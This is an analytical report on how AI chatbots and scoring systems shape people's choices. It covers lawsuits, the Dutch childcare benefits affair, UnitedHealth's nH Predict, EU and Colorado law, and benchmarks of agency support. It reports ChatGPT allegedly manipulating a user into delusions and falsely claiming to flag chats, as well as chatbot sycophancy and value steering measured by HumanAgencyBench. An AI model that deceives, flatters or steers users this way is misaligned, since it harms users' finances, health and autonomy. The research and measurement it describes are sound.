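Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had manipulated him into delusions and caused him financial and reputational harm. OpenAI described his case and six others filed alongside it as heartbreaking. It said it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, including the false claims about flagging, but not whether Brooks would have stayed well without it.

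Converting is the closest of Ullmann-Margalit's categories to his experience. But most converts do not change back within a month, and a belief that lasts three weeks may be better described as an episode of illness or deception than as a new set of values.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper that looks at such harms more broadly. Researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London reviewed existing work on emotional relationships with chatbots and linked these relationships to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and, in some cases, self-harm or suicide. They also noted possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. The article's headline, that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, is a stronger claim than the link the researchers reported.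 People who are already becoming ill may talk to chatbots more, which could explain some of the link, and a review has the same problem as the earlier work it draws on.

### An office worker's savings

*Man loses nearly RM30k following AI-generated advice* (The Star, 2026), which repeats a China Press story, reports that an office worker in China asked the chatbot Doubao how to invest 50,000 yuan he had saved over many years. Doubao recommended starting a business that would give customers access to several language models through one platform. He spent 10,000 yuan on server equipment and 40,000 on 500 accounts with language model services. Problems began almost immediately, and he lost around 50,000 yuan.

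Doubao had called the idea a "blue ocean strategy", meaning a business with few competitors, and had also said that anyone could launch it. But a profitable business that anyone can launch will soon have competitors. The man could have noticed this without knowing anything about software, although people often miss such things when an adviser sounds confident.

He could also have started with five accounts, which at an average of 80 yuan each would have cost 400 yuan and might have been enough to find out whether anybody wanted the service. Instead, he spent all his savings on 500. Still, people lost their savings on bad business ideas long before chatbots, and he might have lost the same money on a friend's suggestion.

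### The computer science student

Alongside the guard, Ji discusses a college student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the degree leads to. The student represents a general type rather than someone a journalist interviewed, so the evidence consists of employment figures.

The best-known figures come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It reports a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it.

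A relative decline compares two groups, so it doesn't require anyone to lose a job. If employment of young people rose from 100 to 120 in less exposed occupations and from 100 to 100.8 in exposed ones, that would also be a relative decline of 16% in the exposed occupations.

In a later update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports that advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a charity. Ji also cites a finding by the National Association of Colleges and Employers that demand for AI skills in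 entry-level jobs has nearly tripled since autumn 2025. So a computer science degree may still be useful, but employers seem to expect more from people who have one.

### Disputes over the cause

Many economists doubt that AI explains the gap. Fortune (2026) lists some other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed earlier overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok, of the investment company Apollo, argued that young people are struggling because companies in general are hiring and firing few people.

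The original study answers some of these objections. Its results held when the researchers left out technology firms, so overhiring in that industry can't fully explain them. They also held when the researchers left out occupations that people can do remotely. The researchers also accounted for shocks to each firm, so a company cutting all its hiring because borrowing had become expensive would not by itself produce the gap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the researchers accept that interest rates affect employment overall but argue that rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

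The timing is harder to explain. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK beginning in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late November of that year. In the revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before generative AI. The patterns also weaken when the researchers account for education, and are stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," but he and his colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

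Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis in a US government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed under the usual definition, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. They found some evidence of a link between graduates' unemployment and how easily people can do an occupation remotely, so the remote-work explanation remains possible.

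Both sets of findings could be right. If a computer science graduate can't find a developer job and manages a shop instead, the unemployment rate doesn't rise. But software employs one fewer young person, and the graduate may well feel that the future they were promised has disappeared.

### Lost choice or ordinary bad luck

The dispute over causes has limited bearing on Ji's argument. If interest rates had caused the whole gap, the student's choice of computer science would have been as free or unfree as if AI had caused it. Students have long trained for booming industries that shrank before they graduated. If this student had tried programming, enjoyed it and known that the market could turn, what happened is best described as ordinary bad luck.

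An AI system might still have affected how the student chose. Suppose the student asked a chatbot in 2023 which degree would be most valuable in the age of AI, and it recommended computer science because earlier graduates had high salaries. Those graduates found jobs before ChatGPT could have affected them, so their salaries were weak evidence of what it would do to junior roles. If the chatbot explained this and the student enrolled anyway, the student knowingly took a risk. If it instead presented the ranking as certain, it made an open question seem settled, as Ji's third premise describes.

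A popular chatbot could also give many students the same recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 junior jobs a year and 1,000 graduates to fill them. If the chatbot persuades another 300 people to take the degree, 300 graduates won't get one of those jobs, even if employers cut no jobs. The advice might have been sound for any one of them if the others hadn't followed it. Newspapers and parents can start a rush like this too, so the concern is more about many people using the same adviser than about AI in particular.

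The student also has more chances to reconsider than readers might infer from the guard's story. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2023 was about to start the third year when Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that now tracks employment monthly by age and exposure to AI. But by the time such evidence appears, a student who has borrowed heavily may be unable to switch.

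## Court and public records on opaque decisions and appeals

Courts and parliamentary committees can order an institution to hand over its files and make officials testify, while journalists depend on what people will tell them. Court and committee records are therefore good evidence of how opacity and blocked recourse work when an institution scores people and acts on the result. The records are also biased, because public inquiries usually examine institutions that have failed, and lawsuits begin with one side's allegations.

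### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards childcare. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the amount after the year ends, so a mistake can leave parents owing money. From 2013 the authority used a risk model trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores.

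One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who examined the applications received no reasons for a high score. Even a helpful official therefore could not have given a full answer to a parent who called to ask what was wrong.

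The model influenced whom officials checked, but it did not set the penalty, and many families came under suspicion without it. A special team investigated childminding agencies and treated their clients as suspects. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman reported on that case in 2017, counting 232 families and calling their treatment disproportionately harsh. It is unclear how many of the families affected across the whole affair were selected by the model, so the affair is better evidence about secrecy and failed appeals than about the accuracy of risk models.

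### Why the parents' objections failed

Officials asked parents to prove their childcare costs, often without saying which document was missing. Parents could send everything they had and be told only that it was not enough. They had a legal right to object, but the Ombudsman found that decisions on objections took far longer than the law allowed, and families went without the benefit while they waited.

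Parents who reached court faced a rule that could ruin them financially over a small mistake. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and a parent paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Including the benefit, the parent had paid the childcare agency €11,500, so a proportionate rule would let them keep about €9,583 and repay €417. The authority instead reclaimed the full €10,000.

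The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could calculate the benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticised the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament itself.

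An explanation of the risk score might have shown the parent in this example exactly why officials had picked their file, but the court would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule. Parents formally had a right to appeal at every stage.

The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from the payment plans it offered to other people who could not pay their debts. Some parents later obtained their files, but officials had blacked out most of the text.

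### What the families lost

Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost homes, jobs or relationships. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The hardest losses to trace are those of children taken into care. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents who had been placed in care since 2015. However, its 2022 study found that child protection measures were no more common in affected families than in otherwise similar ones. This is evidence against a large average effect, but debt could still have been the deciding factor in individual cases. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently returned to their parents from foster care. It also reports that a promised review of all such removals is not going ahead for now.

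Few of these parents can have thought they had a choice. They knew that somebody else had made the decision and that they could not change it. But the harm extended well beyond childcare. A parent who owes €30,000 cannot easily retrain, move for a better job or leave a bad marriage, and no official ever considered those plans.

### Slow and uneven compensation

The government has since set up a compensation scheme. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average. About 60% received the minimum, according to government answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The others must therefore have received about €56,000 on average. Payments totalled just over €1.7 billion, so there were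 roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

Some of the parents recognised as victims may not have been. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments put the number of wrongly recognised parents at 20,000 or more, which would be almost half of the total. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and help for real victims was slower as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

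Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and the government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation handles about 300 of these claims a month and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of around 10,000 claims, which would take until about mid-2029 to clear at the current pace. Some parents are also waiting, once again, for the state to decide on their objections, this time to their assessments. The responsible minister admitted in the Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), a letter to the lower house, that these slow decisions are the other cause of delay.

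On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a case the children brought themselves (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling concerns a single family, but other children may try to rely on it. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have put parliamentary questions about it to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

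### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a program that compares patients with past ones to estimate how long they will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. Patients hospitalized after a fall or a stroke often need some weeks of this care, and Medicare Advantage plans cover it only while it is medically necessary. These plans are private insurers' versions of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people.

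Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the program's estimates instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid for his care until he died about a year later.

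The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. No court has tested either figure. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

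In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, both based on the insurance contract. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that these claims depend on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine who actually made them, and may never need to rule on whether the program's estimates were accurate.

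UnitedHealth asked to initially limit discovery to the named plaintiffs' own cases, and the judge refused. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents about its use of AI. The plaintiffs had lawyers and a live case and waited 28 months for that order, so a patient with a week to decide whether to go home could not learn as much in time.

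The latest filings, from August 2026, concern money. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one way to measure the loss is how much customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the physicians' decisions it promised. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that customers cannot sue over rates filed with a regulator. This dispute matters for people who never appealed, because a customer can have overpaid without receiving a wrongful denial. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota set an April 2027 deadline for the trial experts, and the court has since moved some of the other deadlines. Whether nH Predict made the decisions therefore remains unresolved.

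### What appeal rates can show

People who appeal are not a random sample of those who were refused, so the alleged 90% reversal rate on appeal does not show that nine in ten of UnitedHealth's denials were wrong. The complaint comes close to making that inference.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal, and 180 of them win. If every appeal is decided correctly, the insurer could have made 10,000 wrong denials, with appeals from 180 of the 10,000 patients it wrongly refused and 20 of the 90,000 it correctly refused. Wrongly refused patients would then be 81 times as likely to appeal as correctly refused ones. The insurer could also have made 60,000 wrong denials, if wrongly refused patients were only 6 times as likely to appeal. Without knowing that ratio, we can say only that between 0.18% and 99.98% of the denials were wrong.

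A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the first decision was careless. The doctor may have sent a missing record with the appeal, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth contesting.

Together, the two alleged rates suggest that many people who would have won an appeal never tried. If everyone with a good case had appealed, only 180 people in 100,000 would have had one, and nearly all the rest would have had to realise that they would lose. Frail patients just out of hospital are unlikely to judge their chances that well. Those who would have won may not have known they could appeal, may have been too ill, or may have assumed that the insurer must be right. Some may also have feared paying the nursing home while they waited for an answer.

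Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and providers appealed about 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed 75% of those appealed denials at the first stage. The health research organisation KFF, which looked only at requests for advance approval, found that 11.7% of denials in 2023 were appealed and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The 0.2% in the complaint is far lower. It resembles a figure KFF published for plans sold on the HealthCare.gov marketplace, which are a different kind of insurance, so it may not describe these patients.

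Estimating how many denials are wrong requires checking a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. The inspector general also did this, in a 2022 report. Reviewers examined 250 refusals of advance approval from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 75%, because it covers a different period and a narrower set of decisions. Still, an insurer can plausibly lose most of its appeals while most of its denials are correct, although a 13% error rate would be serious for patients.

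### European rights to challenge and explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

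In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for her, and the agency argued that only the bank had decided anything. Without the ruling, she could have been left with no explanation from either, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency claimed to have made no decision.

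In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had led to that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that companies could tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome, much like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

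The word "solely" remains the weak point of Article 22. Applicants rejected for falling below the law school's cut-off can probably rely on the article because nobody reads their files, but an applicant just above it whom a tired admissions officer rejects after glancing at the score probably can't. Yet the officer's involvement may change little. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 people chose job candidates with or without AI recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. They did so 90.4% of the time when the system was biased towards white candidates, and chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time when it had the opposite bias. The vacancies were invented and the system was simulated, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a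 person's sign-off is enough to make a decision human.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The campaign group Liberties objects to the changes, citing the Dutch affair. The original wording apparently still applies, since governments were still revising the text in May 2026, when officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

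Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output even when a human took the final step. High-risk uses include admission to education, recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, so the admissions officer's applicant would qualify. The institution must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to change the decision.

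The AI Act's original timetable applied this right, set out in Article 86, from August 2026. But in June the Council adopted amendments that postpone the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records. The postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so an applicant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may well hear that no system yet qualifies as high-risk.

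### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers chatbots directly. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

- the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
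- it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The secretly biased shopping assistant that Sabour and colleagues tested would meet most of these conditions, but buying a fitness tracker that is over budget is probably not a significant harm. A chatbot that took commission from a law school and frightened students into turning down other offers would be a much stronger case. A regulator would still have to show that the students would otherwise have chosen differently. A transcript can't prove that, so the regulator might need an experiment or the company's own records of how it tested the chatbot.

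It is unclear whether sycophancy counts as "purposefully" manipulative, because training on people's approval can produce flattery that nobody at the company intended. The ban does not cover the case of the student who drifted into law with the help of accurate, clearly labelled salary rankings, because the chatbot did not deceive anyone.

Few American laws address this. Wilson and Caliskan call a 2025 Texas law a notable exception. The law concerns systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime, which is narrower than their description of it as prohibiting the intentional use of AI to change people's behaviour.

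### Colorado's definition of a consequential decision

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in decisions about people. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions affecting access to jobs, housing, medical care, financial services and similar goods, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it could take effect, and passed a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither law is in force. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

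Colorado's new law keeps the term "consequential decision" and applies when automated technology "materially influences" one. The National Law Review explains that this means the technology plays a meaningful role in the decision, so a human signature should not be enough to avoid the law. After an adverse decision, an institution has 30 days to describe the technology's role, and the law provides for human review. But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the law drops the earlier duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

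Legislators define a consequential decision by what an institution grants or refuses. The definition covers a law school's rejection of an applicant but not a student's choice between two offers, although that choice may change the student's life just as much and be equally hard to undo. These laws therefore don't seem to cover a chatbot that helps the student choose.

### Which rules reach an advisory chatbot

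| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Harm it addresses | Reaches a chatbot that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with Article 15 | In force; changes under discussion | Blocked recourse and opacity | Usually not, because the user decides |
| AI Act Article 86 | Uncertain in practice until December 2027 | Opacity | No, because no institution has taken a decision |
| AI Act Article 5 | In force | Manipulation | Yes, if the conditions on technique and harm are met |
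| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Opacity and blocked recourse | Apparently not |

None of these rules is mainly about false content, so people harmed by it mostly have to rely on older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable because its website's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. He could point to a ticket price and a written policy that contradicted the chatbot, whereas a student whom a general-purpose chatbot wrongly told that law would suit them has no such price or policy to cite.

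The line between advising and deciding is not always clear. If the law school's own chatbot tells people they are unlikely to get in and should not apply, those who take the advice never receive a rejection, so the school has no decision to explain and no appeal to hear. Its published figures would also improve, because it would reject fewer people.

### Rights that start with a decision

Ji objects that research on recourse takes the applicant's aim for granted, and this seems to be true of most of these laws too. The right to contest a refusal is useful only to someone who has asked for something. If months of conversation led a student away from art, the student has no refusal from an art school to contest and no institution to ask for an explanation.

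The law also applies before people have settled on their aims and options. The ban on manipulation applies while a person is still making up their mind. The GDPR requires institutions to tell people about purely automated decisions when collecting their data, so an applicant could in principle learn about a cut-off in time to apply elsewhere. After *SCHUFA*, people can sometimes challenge a score itself, which may affect several later applications.

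Rights that people use only after a decision can also affect the plans they make beforehand. A Dutch parent who knows that an honest mistake will cost €417 can take a job with longer hours and claim the benefit, but one who has seen a neighbour lose €10,000 may decide the job isn't worth the risk. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's point that recourse makes long-term planning reasonable therefore applies even to parents who never receive a letter from the tax authority.

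Legislators could do more to support people's choices before they apply for anything. In England, for example, the law has long required schools to give pupils access to independent careers guidance. The duty has nothing to do with AI, and a school can fulfil it badly, but it supports pupils' choices at that earlier stage.

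## Safeguards for choice and the tests made of them

Most of these laws do not cover a chatbot that only advises, so its developer largely determines how much choice it leaves people. Ji demands existential honesty, ecological rationality and counterfactual reparation from developers and from the institutions that use AI systems. These ideas are fairly practical and are easiest to judge when applied to a particular answer.

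Suppose a warehouse worker who wants to become an electrician asks a chatbot, "Should I quit my job to retrain?" A local college offers a nine-month full-time course for £5,000. The worker spends £1,700 a month and has £10,000 in savings. The college reports that 70% of people who complete the course find work in the trade within a year. The table compares an answer that simply decides for the worker with one that tries to meet Ji's demands.

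| Demand | Answer that simply decides | Answer that tries to meet the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Existential honesty | "Yes, go for it. 70% of graduates find work." | "The 70% leaves out people who dropped out, and no figure can tell you whether you would like the work. I'm also assuming that a job in the trade is what you want most." |
| Ecological rationality | "Hand in your notice now, before the course fills up." | "You would need about £20,300 and you have £10,000. Could anyone support you, or is there an evening course?" |
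| Counterfactual reparation | "Shall I draft your resignation letter?" | "Before you resign, ask whether you could take unpaid leave. I've saved the assumptions behind this advice, so we can check them in three months." |

### Three demands on one answer

Existential honesty means stating what a forecast cannot show, which values it is based on and which alternatives it makes less visible. Part of this is ordinary care with numbers. If 60% of the people who start the course complete it, and 70% of those find work, only 42% of starters become electricians. Ji wants more than this, because even a perfect forecast would leave out how a year of wiring houses might change what the worker cares about. The first answer also defines success as finding a job in the trade, but a parent who wants to be home by five might judge the two jobs by their hours.

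Ecological rationality means fitting guidance to a person's circumstances and margin for error. The fee and nine months of living costs come to £5,000 + 9 × £1,700 = £20,300, about twice the worker's savings, so the worker would run out of money before the end of the third month. The same advice might be safe for someone whose partner earns a good salary, and the chatbot cannot distinguish the two cases without information about the user's circumstances. Ji also warns developers against training systems to favour the most common route to success, or whatever satisfies users soonest.

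Counterfactual reparation addresses the futures that advice closes off. Ji asks developers and institutions to keep durable records of the assumptions and values behind recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and answer for overconfident guidance. Ji also asks them to offer second chances and help people re-enter paths that the advice steered them away from. A chatbot can do a little of this before the worker resigns, by saving a note and suggesting unpaid leave. But it cannot hold a warehouse job open, so employers, colleges and other institutions would have to do most of this work.

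The chatbot can give an opinion and still meet all three demands. The second answer could reasonably begin with "don't resign yet", because that advice follows from the worker's budget, whether or not they would enjoy being an electrician.

### Testing whether chatbots hand decisions back

*HumanAgencyBench*, published in September 2025, measures how far 25 models supported users' agency, including whether they handed important decisions back. For each of six behaviours, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored each message for quality. The designers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and sent every model the most typical message from each group. OpenAI's o3 then marked each reply out of 10, deducting points for listed faults. For example, a model that asked a clarifying question but missed the most important gap in the user's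 message lost four points.

The table gives the average marks as percentages, along with some of the highest scores.

| Behaviour | Average | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | 62.2% to 81.4% for four of the newest models tested |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% | Meta, 56.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | xAI, 50.6% |
| Handing back important decisions | 39.2% | Anthropic, 59.5% |
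| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 62.0% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models, 89% to 94% |

On important decisions, Google's models averaged 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Scores also varied widely within a single company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1-Mini at 2.1%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Models had declined to decide until the designers added reasons such as the user's stress, so modest pressure seems to have been enough to change many of their answers.

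Anthropic's models handed decisions back most often but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. In the value manipulation tests, the user cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to give up a conventional benefit, such as money, to get it. Models lost marks for steering the user towards the conventional benefit. A chatbot could therefore tell the warehouse worker that the decision was theirs and still argue for the better-paid job. However, the worker's priorities are much less strange than a love of palindromes, so a chatbot might be less likely to steer the worker away from them.

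Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Scores for Anthropic's models on keeping social boundaries, which includes turning down requests to be a user's partner or financial adviser, fell from about 90% for most Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. Over roughly the same period, several companies' models became much more likely to ask clarifying questions.

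### Models marking models

One language model wrote these tests and another, o3, marked the replies, including its own. The designers repeated the marking of 20 models with three other judges, which ranked the models in nearly the same order. On important decisions, agreement between o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.927, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Similar models may share the same mistakes, so the designers also asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies. o3 agreed with the people's average mark more closely (0.583) than a single person agreed with the average of the others (0.320). But people who disagree this much don't provide a very firm standard, and a reply that one person considers respectful may seem evasive to another.

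The designers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and advise developers not to treat its scores as targets. This seems wise, because a developer could raise the score for important decisions by training a model to end every reply with "only you can decide", which would not help the warehouse worker with their budget.

Each test in *HumanAgencyBench* consists of one message and one reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in six-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. In one example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, presses for a direct answer, and then mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. A judge model checks whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests.

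Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. These totals cover topics from privacy to physical health, so they are weak evidence about choice in particular. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, so harmful behaviour is presumably much rarer in ordinary conversations. In the cases that outside experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge model's 83.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

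Neither benchmark measures what Ji calls meta-capacity, the ability to form and revise one's aims, because simulated users can't lose the habit of thinking for themselves. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a test that would come closer, by measuring whether months of help leave a person more or less able to act alone. The warning signs it suggests include attempting less without the AI system and repeatedly delegating decisions that the person could reasonably make. To run this test, researchers would have to follow real users and compare them with similar people who had no such help.

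### Thinking before seeing the advice

Hospitals have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor's first guess. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three times out of four, offered suggestions with explanations. The ordinary designs showed these immediately, but in the designs meant to make people think, participants first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

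When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with the designs that made them think, and 49% with no AI. Making people think therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Over all the questions, however, people scored about the same with the two kinds of design, 56% and 57%, and better than the 42% they scored with no AI. These averages imply that people who had to think did slightly worse when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67% instead of 72%. Designs that make people think are therefore most useful where wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good, which may be true of deciding whether to resign from a job.

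The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it found both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with the thinking designs, up from 2% with the ordinary ones. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier task of picking out the ingredient.

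People found the thinking designs more complex but disliked them only mildly. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they rated the thinking designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that was not significant. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance and reduce trust.

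A chatbot could easily use the first of these designs by asking the warehouse worker which way they were leaning, and why, before giving its opinion. The worker could then compare their own reasons with the chatbot's. But the meal task had a right answer, so the experiment shows that thinking first helps people catch an adviser's errors, not that it helps them work out what they want.

### Training chatbots to give fewer verdicts

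Cheng and colleagues, who studied how often people use chatbots as oracles, also tried to make the chatbots' replies less oracular, meaning less likely to supply the interpretation, judgement or decision. In their example, someone asks whether to do a PhD. An oracular reply advises them to do it, while other replies might help them reflect or describe what PhD programmes involve.

The simplest method was to add a sentence to the prompt about what the user wanted. All seven models tested gave fewer oracular replies when told that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. Telling models to think about the user's long-term goals was not enough.

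The researchers also let each model guess the user's goal before replying. Three large commercial models guessed that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, while four smaller models did so at most 8% of the time. Many oracular replies may therefore begin with an untested assumption, which a chatbot could check by asking, "Do you want my verdict, or help thinking it through?"

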